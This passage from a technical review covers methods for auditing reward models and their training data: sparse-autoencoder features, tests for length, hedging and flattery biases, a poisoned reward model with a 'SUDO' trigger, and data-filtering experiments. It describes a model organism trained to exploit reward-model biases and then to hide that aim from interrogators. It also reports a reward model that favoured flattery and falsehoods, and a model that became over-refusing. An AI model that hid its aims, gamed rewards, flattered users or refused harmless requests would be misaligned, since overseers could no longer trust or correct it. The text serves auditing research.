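- They added a phrase such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse response and a warning to the better one.
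- In a reward model that other researchers had deliberately trained on poisoned data, they put the trigger word "SUDO" in the prompt.

Paraphrasing reversed 31–53% of the correct preferences on HH-RLHF, depending on the model, and the added phrases reversed 27–76%. It is debatable whether a warning that a response "may be harmful or misleading" should leave its score unchanged.

The paper calls a feature unstable if the difference in its activation between the two responses changes a lot on average when the pair is altered. A small neural network that received these differences distinguished altered HH-RLHF pairs from unaltered ones with at least 92% accuracy. When it received raw activations instead, it was close to chance on paraphrases. The SAE has an extra advantage here because it processes each token before the researchers average over the response, whereas averaging raw activations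 blurs the tokens together. An encoder with random weights would share that advantage, so it would have been a useful control. Accuracy on paraphrases fell from 95% to 73% when Claude wrote them instead of GPT-4o, which suggests that the network had partly learned GPT-4o's style.

To repair the preferences, the researchers suppressed the 200 features whose activation rose most in altered text. They also tried a learned correction, which leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a weighted sum of all SAE features to its score. The table shows the percentage of reversed HH-RLHF preferences in the poisoned model that each method corrected.

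| Method | Paraphrase | Added phrases | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing the 200 selected features | 35.4 | 50.4 | 95.1 |
| Suppressing 200 random features | 34.8 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
| Learned correction | 26.6 | 92.0 | 21.3 |

The selected features are clearly responsible for the trigger word's effect, but on paraphrases, suppressing them works no better than suppressing random features. Every altered pair starts out wrong, and the rephrasing stops as soon as the preference flips, so the two scores are probably close and almost any disturbance will correct some pairs. It will also reverse some correct preferences, and suppressing the selected features reversed about 15% of those on unaltered pairs. In one of the other reward models, the same method lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83% to 60%. The learned correction had little effect on general accuracy.

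The trigger word is the only case here where the flaw is known to come from the training data. An auditor might be able to use the features that respond to it to find the poisoned pairs, but the researchers used those features only to correct the model's scores.

### Good reasoning or finished answers?

A feature that separates high-scoring from low-scoring responses may track something much simpler than quality. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features of good reasoning. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from a public collection that models had generated during reinforcement learning. They then trained an SAE on the activations these texts produced in Llama-3.1-8B. Because this is an ordinary language model, the study tests what features mean when texts are sorted by reward,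 not what happens inside a reward model.

The researchers selected SAE features that separated the two groups. Those features scored 0.79 on a scale where 0 means that the groups overlap and 1 means that they are compact and far apart. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. An SAE trained on ordinary text had no feature that met the same selection threshold.

The groups also differed in length and format. The median high-reward answer was 1,211 words long and the median low-reward answer 453. The final answer was boxed, as is usual in mathematics, in 99% of the high-reward group and 69% of the low-reward group. All the high-reward answers closed their reasoning section, compared with 83% of the low-reward answers. A classifier given only the length and these two markers separated the groups with an AUC of 0.70, and one that counted words and phrases reached 0.84. Features that seem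 to indicate good reasoning may therefore indicate that the model finished its answer.

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation largely reflects completeness. But length alone gave an AUC of only 0.60, and the word-counting classifier did only slightly worse than before when they removed digits and the phrases that mark a final answer. The groups must also differ in other ways, perhaps in the problems they address.

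Preference pairs avoid that last problem because both responses answer the same prompt, but one can still be longer or more complete. SARM's "calculations and programming" feature may be a case of this. Two of its three example texts are sentences that announce a boxed final answer, so its positive weight could reward finishing a problem as much as solving it correctly. SAFER divides by length when it scores a pair but not when it selects features, so if chosen responses are longer on average, a feature equally common in chosen and rejected text will look slightly safe. Before naming a feature after a quality such as correctness or safety, an auditor can easily check how well length and a few formatting markers predict the labels.

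## Reward-model biases and whether they come from the data

Checks like these reveal correlations. To show that a reward model responds to length itself, researchers have to change a response's length, keep its content the same and compare the rewards. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on five open reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three belong to Skywork's V2 series and share a training pipeline but start from different language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B). The fourth is Ai2's reward model, also built on Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth is older and built on DeBERTa, a small language model that predates today's chatbots.

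For the length test, a language model wrote two answers to each GSM8K math problem, one correct and one wrong, both around 175 words. It then padded the correct answer to about 480 words. A reward model that rewards correctness should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with and without the padding.

### Projecting a direction out

The same answers supply a probe for verbosity. Fein and colleagues recorded the activation h at the last token of the final layer, just before the scoring head, and took the difference between two averages:

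p = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

Here h̄⁺ is the average over padded answers, h̄⁻ is the average over concise ones, and the division gives p a length of 1. This is a difference-of-means probe, built in much the same way as a persona vector. To remove the bias, they subtracted the part of each activation that lies along p:

h′ = h − α (p·h) p

With α = 1, nothing remains along p. To remove several biases at once, they first made the probes perpendicular to one another.

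Applying the scoring head w to h′ gives the corrected reward:

r′ = r − α (p·h)(w·p)

Suppose w·p is −2, and p·h is 1.5 for a padded answer and 0.5 for a concise one. The scoring head then subtracts 3 points from the padded answer and 1 point from the concise one. Projection cancels both deductions, so the padded answer gains 2 points relative to the concise one. Replacing w with w − α(w·p)p has the same effect, so the method is equivalent to editing only the scoring head. It needs no retraining, but it removes any useful information that lies along p.

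The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise | Padded | Padded, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The DeBERTa model has the familiar bias towards longer answers. It cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones of the same length, and its 83.7% score comes from picking the longer text. The four newer models have the opposite bias and lose between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct answer is padded. Some of that loss may be justified, because an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the padding and may have added mistakes.

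The newer models penalise verbosity in mathematics answers whose content is fixed, but not in more varied responses. On RewardBench 2, their rewards still rise with length, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. When the three Skywork models score 64 answers to the same open-ended request, they give slightly higher rewards to the longer ones. An auditor who tested only one kind of response would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

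### Hedging, position and flattery

To test for a bias against uncertainty, Fein and colleagues took questions from four benchmarks and began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is". Hedging a correct answer made it 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to outscore a wrong answer stated directly. The penalty ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. When both answers to a mathematics question were wrong, the newer models preferred the hedged one at most 6% of the time. HH-RLHF's labels also penalise uncertainty, but uncertainty in that dataset is mixed up with evasiveness, whereas the answers in this test differ only in their opening words.

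Projection brought the average penalty to within four points of zero in every model. Before projection, the Skywork Llama model preferred direct wording for 99.7% of the correct answers on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU when it could identify the right answer, and for 98.6% when it could not. After projection, the rates were 65.4% and 33.7%, so the preference had become a useful signal of whether the model could identify the right answer.

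The right projection strength varies between models. In another test, each answer ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers measured the correlation between the confidence level a model preferred and whether it had picked the correct answer. Full projection raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Skywork Qwen 8B model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Skywork Llama model. Half-strength projection left the Llama model at 0.35. A developer would need questions with known answers to choose the strength.

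Fein and colleagues also count position bias, a preference for options in a particular place in a list, among the biases that a linear fix can correct, but the evidence is mixed. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, projection reduced the variation in DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but the variation for the Skywork Llama model stayed at about 7.6 points.

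These corrections did little harm. Removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The practical gains were also small. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and all of the improvement came from DeBERTa.

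Flattery, meaning agreement with a user who is mistaken, proved harder to remove. The researchers tested for it with questions that ended with the user's suggested answer. Even on questions they could otherwise answer correctly, the reward models preferred a response that agreed with a wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers then built a probe for agreement and projected out its direction. On a set of reasoning tasks, this lowered the Skywork Qwen 8B model's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16%. But the direction for agreement is the same whether or not the user is right, so removing it also lowered the model's acceptance of correct suggestions, from 57% to 16.8% on questions it had got wrong by itself.

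The last bias concerns style. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how much more predictable a response was to that model than to the other nine, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Such text may score higher because it is better rather than because of its style.

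Fein and colleagues class style, like flattery, as a bias that a linear fix cannot remove, but their evidence for style is weaker. A classifier trained on the activations detected style with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing a single direction reduced the AUC to between 0.53 and 0.62. In the same test, the AUC for length, which they count as easy to fix, fell to between 0.51 and 0.77.

### Finding biases from the scores alone

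Each of these probes started with a suspicion. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to generate the suspicions. Their method needs no access to activations. It shows a language model several responses to a prompt, along with their rewards, and asks what the high-scoring ones have in common. To test a proposed property A, another language model rewrites responses to add or remove it while changing as little else as possible. This gives two measures:

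R(A) = average of [ r(response with A) − r(response without A) ]

J(A) = share of pairs in which an LLM judge prefers the response with A

A property counts as a bias if R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning the reward model favours something the judge dislikes. The procedure keeps the most promising candidates, generates variations on them and tests again.

Wang and colleagues applied this to the Skywork Llama model, which then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. On questions about politics, one sampled response contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling errors as a candidate bias. Spelling errors lowered the reward, and so did the next variation, repeated words. Extra spacing between words came next and raised the reward by 0.91 points. The search ended with triple spaces, which raised it by 0.41 points, although the judge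 preferred the triple-spaced text only 3% of the time. An auditor would be unlikely to think of this bias and build a probe for it.

More worryingly, the search found that the reward model favoured unsourced quotations from named officials in answers to questions about events that never happened. The researchers then tested a broader version of this bias by having responses rewritten to include specific, plausible falsehoods. The rewrites raised the average reward by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred them in only 16% of pairs.

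The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, of which 10 held up on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge. A "bias" here means a disagreement with Claude, though the researchers also dropped candidates they did not think people would find undesirable. Some of the remaining 17 are debatable, such as suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory. The method can miss rare properties. When the researchers planted known biases, the language model proposed the right one most often if a good share of the sampled responses had the property and a good share did not.

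In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a prompt, instead of sampling answers. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and these models have vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

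One developer's reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", while the same developer's Llama version scored "freedom" highest. The Llama version also scored "homosexuals" lower than almost any other token, placing it among fragments of computer code. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and for five of the ten models this remained true on the main prompt after the researchers controlled for how positive each word is. One-word answers are an unusual test, but the researchers saw similar patterns in longer sequences optimised for high or low reward.

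Methods that use only scores have therefore been better at discovering unexpected biases. Wang and colleagues also tried to find SAE features that raise the reward for bad reasons, and describe their first attempts as "not as fruitful", though they still consider the approach viable. Internals have been more useful once someone has identified the bias. A probe can then help repair the bias with little effort, and a failed repair suggests that the bias is entangled with something useful, as it was for flattery. But neither probes nor scores show whether training pairs caused the bias, or which ones did.

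### Labels and response pairs

A reward model might acquire a bias from its labels, the choice of responses to compare, the language model it started as, or curators who overcorrected an earlier bias. Formatting biases offer the clearest evidence that the data alone can cause a bias.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every one that contained the format they were studying. They then added a few pairs in which the same response appeared with and without that format, and always labelled the formatted version as better. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B on this data and tested them on 200 similar pairs. An unbiased reward model would score the formatted version higher half the time.

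| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest set of planted pairs, at most about 100, shifted the preference for lists by 20 points. Planted pairs have an unusually strong effect because their two responses differ only in format and the same format is preferred every time. The test pairs also came from the same process as the planted ones. An accidental bias of the same size in ordinary data would probably have less effect.

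Another comparison in the paper shows that ordinary data can still produce a strong bias. A reward model trained with UltraFeedback's own formatted pairs left in preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. When the researchers deleted every pair with either format before training, the rates were 49% and 52.5%. Both reward models started from the same language model, so the data accounts for nearly all of this bias. However, the deletion removed 57% of the pairs and lowered the reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat from 98.3% to 92.2%.

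The effect on bold text is hard to predict from the labels. In a standard version of UltraFeedback, bold text appears in 3.2% of the preferred responses and 2.6% of the others, a difference an auditor would probably not investigate.

These results do not establish that the labels are wrong. Some labels may well reward formatting directly, since GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings and a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, preferred the bold version of otherwise identical responses 89.5% of the time. But a response with a list may also be better organised. In that case, the label is right and the dataset has too few pairs that separate format from content.

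A similar problem could explain the low scores for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for these groups appear mostly in unsafe responses that annotators rightly rejected, and too rarely in good ones. If so, the flaw is in which responses the dataset includes, as it was for sustainability in Community Alignment.

### Correcting too far

Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' bias against padded answers to developers' attempts to remove the old bias towards length by curating the training data. This is plausible, but the study doesn't compare these models with versions trained without that curation.

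Zhang and colleagues compared a reward model with a version that other researchers had retrained on data designed to remove several biases. Although the new data had not targeted formatting, the model's preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, and its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. The original model slightly favoured an affirmative tone, at 59.5%, while the retrained version disliked one, at 30.5%.

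Correcting a reward model directly can have similar side effects on the model trained with it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against the Skywork Llama reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident, and fewer answers to open-ended trivia questions were correct. A model trained without the penalty kept its original confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

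Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. Training changes which responses a model writes, and the new responses may exploit a weakness that the fixed set barely tests. Of 30 published works on reducing such biases, none reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. The same problem applies to a good result on RewardBench 2 after projection.

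### What the base model contributes

The Skywork models allow a rough comparison between the effects of training data and base model, because the first two reward models in the table share a training pipeline and the first and third share a base model.

| Measure | Skywork, Llama 8B | Skywork, Qwen 8B | Ai2, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost when a correct answer is padded | 7.5 | 13.9 | 25.0 |
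| Points lost when a correct answer is hedged | 27.1 | 23.1 | 22.6 |
| Agrees with a wrong suggestion | 30.8% | 23.7% | 58.3% |

All three biases point the same way in every model, but their sizes differ. Changing the training recipe affected the padding and flattery biases more than changing the base model did. With only three models, and recipes that differ in more than their data, this is suggestive at best. The style results also fit this pattern, as the two Skywork models differed little in the weight they gave to text typical of Llama-3.1-8B (correlations of 0.19 and 0.17) or of Qwen3-8B (0.08 and 0.06), so neither particularly favoured the style of its own base model.

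*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of inheritance in a follow-up to the one-word experiment. The study used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "freedom", or with communion, such as "love" and "friends". Across 27 positively worded prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing instead.

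The same difference already existed in the language models that these reward models started from, including the versions with no instruction tuning. To compare the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama, the researchers adapted DPO's implicit reward. If p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's, the score is

½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps tokens that neither model would produce from dominating the list. A token with p = 0.4 and q = 0.1 scores −0.35. A token with probabilities of a billionth and a trillionth has a far larger log ratio but scores almost zero. Of about 85,000 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest. The marker for bold text scored lowest, so base models also differ in their formatting habits.

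The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference pairs and settings. On 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. With a different dataset, removing most of the gap took about 100,000 pairs. Qwen-based reward models, which favour communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, still differed from both after that many pairs.

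Since only the base model differed, it must have caused the gap. A likely explanation is that few preference pairs concern values such as love and freedom, so training leaves the base model's associations largely in place. An auditor who searched the dataset for the pairs that taught a reward model to value freedom might then find none, because the flaw would be a lack of relevant data. However, a preference for love over freedom is not obviously a flaw, and the experiment covers only two kinds of words and models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. It does not show that a preference for flattery or a dislike of hedging has the same origin.

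### A model that exploits biases and hides it

A model can also learn about reward-model biases from documents that describe them. Anthropic used this method to train a model with a hidden aim of exploiting such biases, then asked teams of auditors to uncover that aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 invented biases, such as favoring responses that recommend films or include unnecessary decimal places. They then used DPO to train it to exploit most of these biases. The model also began to exploit five biases that they had left out of the DPO data, which suggests that it had learned a general aim. A final round of DPO trained it to conceal that aim.

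Before the final round, an automated interrogator based on Claude could get the model to confess. Afterwards it almost never could, even when the interrogator knew the biases. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation also failed, as did having it continue a text about an assistant with strange habits. The model's own habits were still visible, since it kept adding film recommendations to unrelated answers, but the black-box methods did not reveal the reason for them.

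The researchers then applied a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama model. They added up each feature's activation at the start of the model's replies to the DPO prompts and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One feature was active where the model exploited a bias, across behaviors as different as recommending films and encouraging people to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents about reward models, so the behaviors and the documents seem to be connected inside the model.

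Sheshadri and colleagues describe the feature as related to reinforcement learning, but in the original model it responds mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and only partly to machine learning. They also knew which biases they had planted, which made the pattern much easier to recognise. They did not repeat the exercise with human auditors, and say they are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped a team uncover the model's aim.

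## Does correcting the flagged data change the model?

When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues deleted every formatted pair from UltraFeedback, their reward model lost nearly all of its preference for bold text and lists. Other attempts to fix models by changing their data have achieved much less. Even if a ranking identifies the right examples, removing them may not help, because the model may learn the same behaviour from the remaining examples or may have learned it earlier in training. The only way to know whether a correction works is to retrain the model on the corrected data.

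### How a retraining test works

An experimenter first trains a baseline model on all the data and measures the behaviour. They then remove, flip or rewrite the highest-ranked examples and train a second model from the same starting checkpoint with the same settings. Removing examples also reduces the amount of training, so they train a third model with the same number of examples removed at random. In one experiment described below, removing a random half of the data cut the rate of misaligned answers by a quarter, although the proportion of bad examples stayed the same. Without the random control, a useless ranking would have appeared to help modestly.

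An experimenter who knows which source the bad examples came from can also remove that whole source. This shows roughly how much any ranking of the examples could achieve. If removing the source doesn't help, the problem has another cause.

Training runs also differ by chance. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, kept the training data in the same order in every run so that reshuffling could not explain their results. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, averaged results over ten runs with different random seeds. They also split their ranked data into ten equal parts and trained a separate model on each. Since every model gets the same amount of data, the behaviour should weaken steadily from the first part to the last if the ranking is right.

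### Why flipping a label claims more than removing the pair

Removing a preference pair assumes only that the model will be better without it, while flipping its label assumes that the opposite label is right. If the two responses are equally good, removal loses little, but flipping replaces one arbitrary preference with another.

Flipping a label also changes training more than removing the pair does. If the model scores the chosen response Δ points above the rejected one, training on the recorded label pushes that gap wider with strength σ(−Δ). Removing the pair eliminates this push. Flipping the label also adds a push of strength σ(Δ) in the opposite direction, for a total change of 1. When Δ is zero, that is twice the effect of removal. When Δ is 2, removal changes the push by only 0.12, so flipping has about eight times the effect. Flipping a correct label that the model has already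 learned is therefore much more harmful than removing the pair.

A list therefore needs to be fairly accurate for flipping its labels to be worthwhile. Flipping the 100 pairs that Min and colleagues flagged most strongly would have reduced the number of wrong labels among them only from 47 to 38.

Yeh and Li's benchmark tested removal and flipping versions of five cleaning methods on four datasets. Removing flagged pairs gave a higher average reward than flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Removal beat training on the original data in 13 cases, while flipping did so in three. The best method removed pairs when a majority of six public reward models disagreed with the label. It earned the highest average reward on all four datasets, ahead of a single LLM judge, GPT-4o.

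However, the main comparison has no control that removes data at random. Two methods that selected 6,000 prompts for complexity or variety, without using the labels, also raised the average reward on three of the four datasets. Some of the gains from cleaning may therefore not come from correcting labels.

Flipping labels worked better than removing data in Goodfire's experiment on OLMo 2, reducing harmful responses by 78%, compared with 63% for removal. Flipping also greatly improved the safety of Movva and colleagues' reward model trained on LMArena votes. In both cases, the researchers wanted the opposite of the behaviour the labels favoured, whether or not each label was a mistake.

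### A filtering test on OLMo 3

The most discouraging results come from a 2026 study by Rosser and Lee. They started with OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, in which Ai2 trains the model on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They then trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on about 25,000 SFT examples, a 1% sample of the data Ai2 uses for the "thinking" version of the model.

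They looked for behaviours that were stronger after this training and settled on seven:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal on political questions
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to 100 questions against a rubric. Rosser and Lee ranked the training examples in four ways. The first used a probe fitted to responses that a larger OLMo model had written to show either a lot of the behaviour or none. The second measured how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on each training example, and compared that shift with the one on prompts that bring out the behaviour. The third used EK-FAC, and the fourth used an LLM judge, Gemini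 3 Flash, which scored each example from −5 to 5.

Removing the top 10% of the data beat random removal only for refusal, and removing the top 25% rarely beat it. The probe's apparent success with ethical frameworks came from a training run that had failed to turn the model into an assistant, and that model scored low on every other behaviour too. The tendency to present both sides declined no faster when Rosser and Lee removed more and more of the data the LLM judge had ranked highest than when they removed data at random.

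The result for validating feelings is especially surprising because fewer than 0.2% of the training examples contain both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Removing 10% of the data could easily have removed them all. But Rosser and Lee do not report whether it did, and they asked their judge mainly about deference, compliance and hedging. Searching for these words would have been a stronger test.

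The test with bold text has no such gap. Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training data, leaving the words as they were, and the share of answers that used bold did not fall. The model also learned most of the behaviours when they trained it on coding problems alone, though bold text and validating feelings were less prominent and refusal did not increase. Refusal was the one behaviour whose cause they could both remove and restore, since the model began to refuse again when they added the quarter of the data that the probe or judge had ranked highest for refusal.

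#### The positive control

As a basic check of their rankings, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.72% of the time. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| Selection method | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
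|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| Known source | 100% | 0% |

Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the gap of less than two points between EK-FAC and random removal could easily be due to chance. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky advice than the activation method did, but the model trained on its filtered data gave twice as many misaligned answers. Misalignment evidently depends on which bad examples remain as well as how many.

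The control shows that the methods can find a flaw that fills half the dataset and comes from a single source. This is an easy test for the judge because the flawed examples share a subject, finance, and a search for financial vocabulary might have found them nearly as well. Still, it is hard to attribute the failures on the seven behaviours to the rankings alone, since stripping out bold text needed no ranking.

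### Taught and elicited behaviours

Rosser and Lee suspect that their SFT run taught the model few of these behaviours. On their account, the mid-trained model can already act as an assistant that presents both sides or cites ethical theories, but it often fails to stay in that role. Fine-tuning on almost any assistant-like data would make it stay in the role more consistently and bring out all of these behaviours together, so no small group of examples would be responsible for them.

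The mid-trained model gave a usable assistant answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after the researchers' fine-tuning, so part of the apparent change in behaviour could be a change in how often the model answers properly. To test this, the researchers counted only usable answers, or began the model's reasoning with "Okay,". Either way, the gap in behaviour narrowed, and for some behaviours it disappeared. It remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, the same behaviours that the coding data had brought out less.

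For the other test, they took answers in which Ai2's fully trained model showed one of the behaviours, cut each answer just before the behaviour appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue. The mid-trained model usually showed the behaviour too. The exceptions were validating feelings and refusal, so they consider those two behaviours taught by later training.

The distinction between taught and elicited behaviours explains much of the pattern but does not predict when filtering will work. Validating feelings seems to be taught, yet filtering did not reduce it. Bold text looks taught in one test and elicited in the other. Rosser and Lee acknowledge that SFT might teach the behaviours through faint signals spread across all the data, which would make them just as hard to filter.

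The mid-training data already included Tulu 3 examples, and Ai2 built its SFT data partly by reworking Tulu 3, so removing an example from the SFT data may leave a near-copy that the model has already seen. When Rosser and Lee started from the model before mid-training and trained it for four times as long, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. If filtering fails, an auditor may need to look at earlier stages of training.

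The study's small scale limits how far these results generalise. Ai2's own SFT model gives usable answers 98% of the time, twice the rate of the study's reduced version, and a small adapter trained on little data may be less able to override the model's earlier behaviour. The study also tested SFT, not preference training. DPO normally starts from a model that already acts as an assistant, so there is less of that role left to elicit. Both responses in a pair are also usually written in an assistant's style, and what they share tends to cancel in the gradient. Filtering may therefore work better on preference data, as it did for harmful compliance in OLMo 2 and formatting in UltraFeedback.

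But most of the successes with preference data also concern refusal, the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter. When Bhalla and colleagues deleted every pair whose chosen response contained a web address, most of the increase in invented links remained. The UltraFeedback result is the clearest exception, and it required removing 57% of the pairs.

### Rewriting the response

The small effect of removing an influential example may mean that the ranking is wrong, or that removal is a weak way to use the ranking. Luo and colleagues separated these possibilities by making different changes to the same examples. Their target behaviour was declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to rank the SFT data for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They then took the 2.5% of examples that should most encourage this behaviour ("helpful")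 and the 2.5% that should most discourage it ("harmful").

Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and erratic effects, sometimes opposite to what the scores predicted. Luo and colleagues then kept each prompt and replaced its response with one that declined to answer. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined after training.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
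|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting influential examples clearly worked better than rewriting random ones. Replacing the responses with ones that answered anyway had the opposite effect. This makes sense because deletion only removes an example's contribution, while rewriting the response replaces it with a new one.

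The models also became somewhat too cautious. When OLMo 2 7B declined to answer, the question was unanswerable 77% of the time with the original data and 68–71% of the time after the influential examples were rewritten. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

Both ends of the ranking worked. On the smallest model, unsigned influence scores gave results close to those from signed scores. The scores seem to identify prompts that are relevant to the behaviour, whether or not the current response is bad. This can help an auditor decide where to write better examples, but it does not identify mistaken labels. Luo and colleagues compared influence with several other gradient methods, a probe and the training loss, and influence did best. They did not try an LLM judge, which could simply have picked out the unanswerable questions.

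Rewriting flagged data to improve safety also made the model refuse many more harmless questions. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the "helpful" examples as refusals, OLMo 2 7B's safety score on adversarial harmful prompts rose from 79.2% to 88.0%. But its score on XSTest, which tests whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, fell from 51.6% to 25.2%. Rewriting random examples changed neither score much. Luo and colleagues attribute the problem to a target set that covered safety too broadly.

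These experiments also used SFT. In a preference pair, a developer could rewrite either response, and the effect would depend on how the new response differs from the other one. Rewriting doesn't always help, as Rosser and Lee's experiment with bold text shows.

### Can influence scores predict retraining?

Before these tests, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had already questioned influence functions on language models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral on 20 harmful examples mixed with ordinary ones, then looked for the training example with the most influence on each harmful answer. When half the data was harmful, DataInf ranked a harmful example first 92.5% of the time. When only 8% was harmful, it did so 7.3% of the time for Llama 2 and 10% for Mistral, about as often as a random guess. Ranking by activation similarity still put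 a harmful example first at least 96% of the time.

Activation similarity was less thorough than that figure suggests. When 8% of the data was harmful, its top 20 contained about half of the harmful examples for Llama 2 but only 16% for Mistral. An auditor would quickly find a first harmful example but could miss most of the others.

Li, Zhao and colleagues blame approximations to the inverse Hessian, which end up close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and gradients that become unreliable as training converges. They also argue that changes in a model's weights do not track changes in its behaviour, because harmful and harmless data moved the weights equally far. This last argument is weak because an influence score depends on the direction in which the weights move, and weights can move equally far in different directions.

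At least in small models, gradient-based scores can closely predict how test loss changes when a model is retrained without some of its data. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tests a method that follows the course of training instead of assuming that training has reached a minimum. The researchers repeatedly left out 1% of the data, retrained a 152-million-parameter model, and compared the change in test loss with the summed scores of the omitted data. The median correlation was 0.99 in three of the four stretches of training they studied and 0.86 in the fourth, when the model first began to answer correctly.

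These results don't necessarily conflict with Rosser and Lee's. Influence scores estimate small changes in loss, whereas Rosser and Lee measured what the model wrote. A model can become slightly less likely to produce a phrase and still produce it in nearly every answer.

### What DATE-LM shows

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that compares attribution methods on three practical tasks, and no method was best at all three. Gradient methods did no better than random selection at choosing fine-tuning data to improve a particular skill, but they did better at tracing planted falsehoods, such as training examples that replaced Italy with Canada. For each method, the researchers removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each falsehood and retrained an 8-billion-parameter model. The retrained model repeated the falsehoods 1% of the time with the best gradient method,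 compared with 20% for activation similarity and 27% for a word search.

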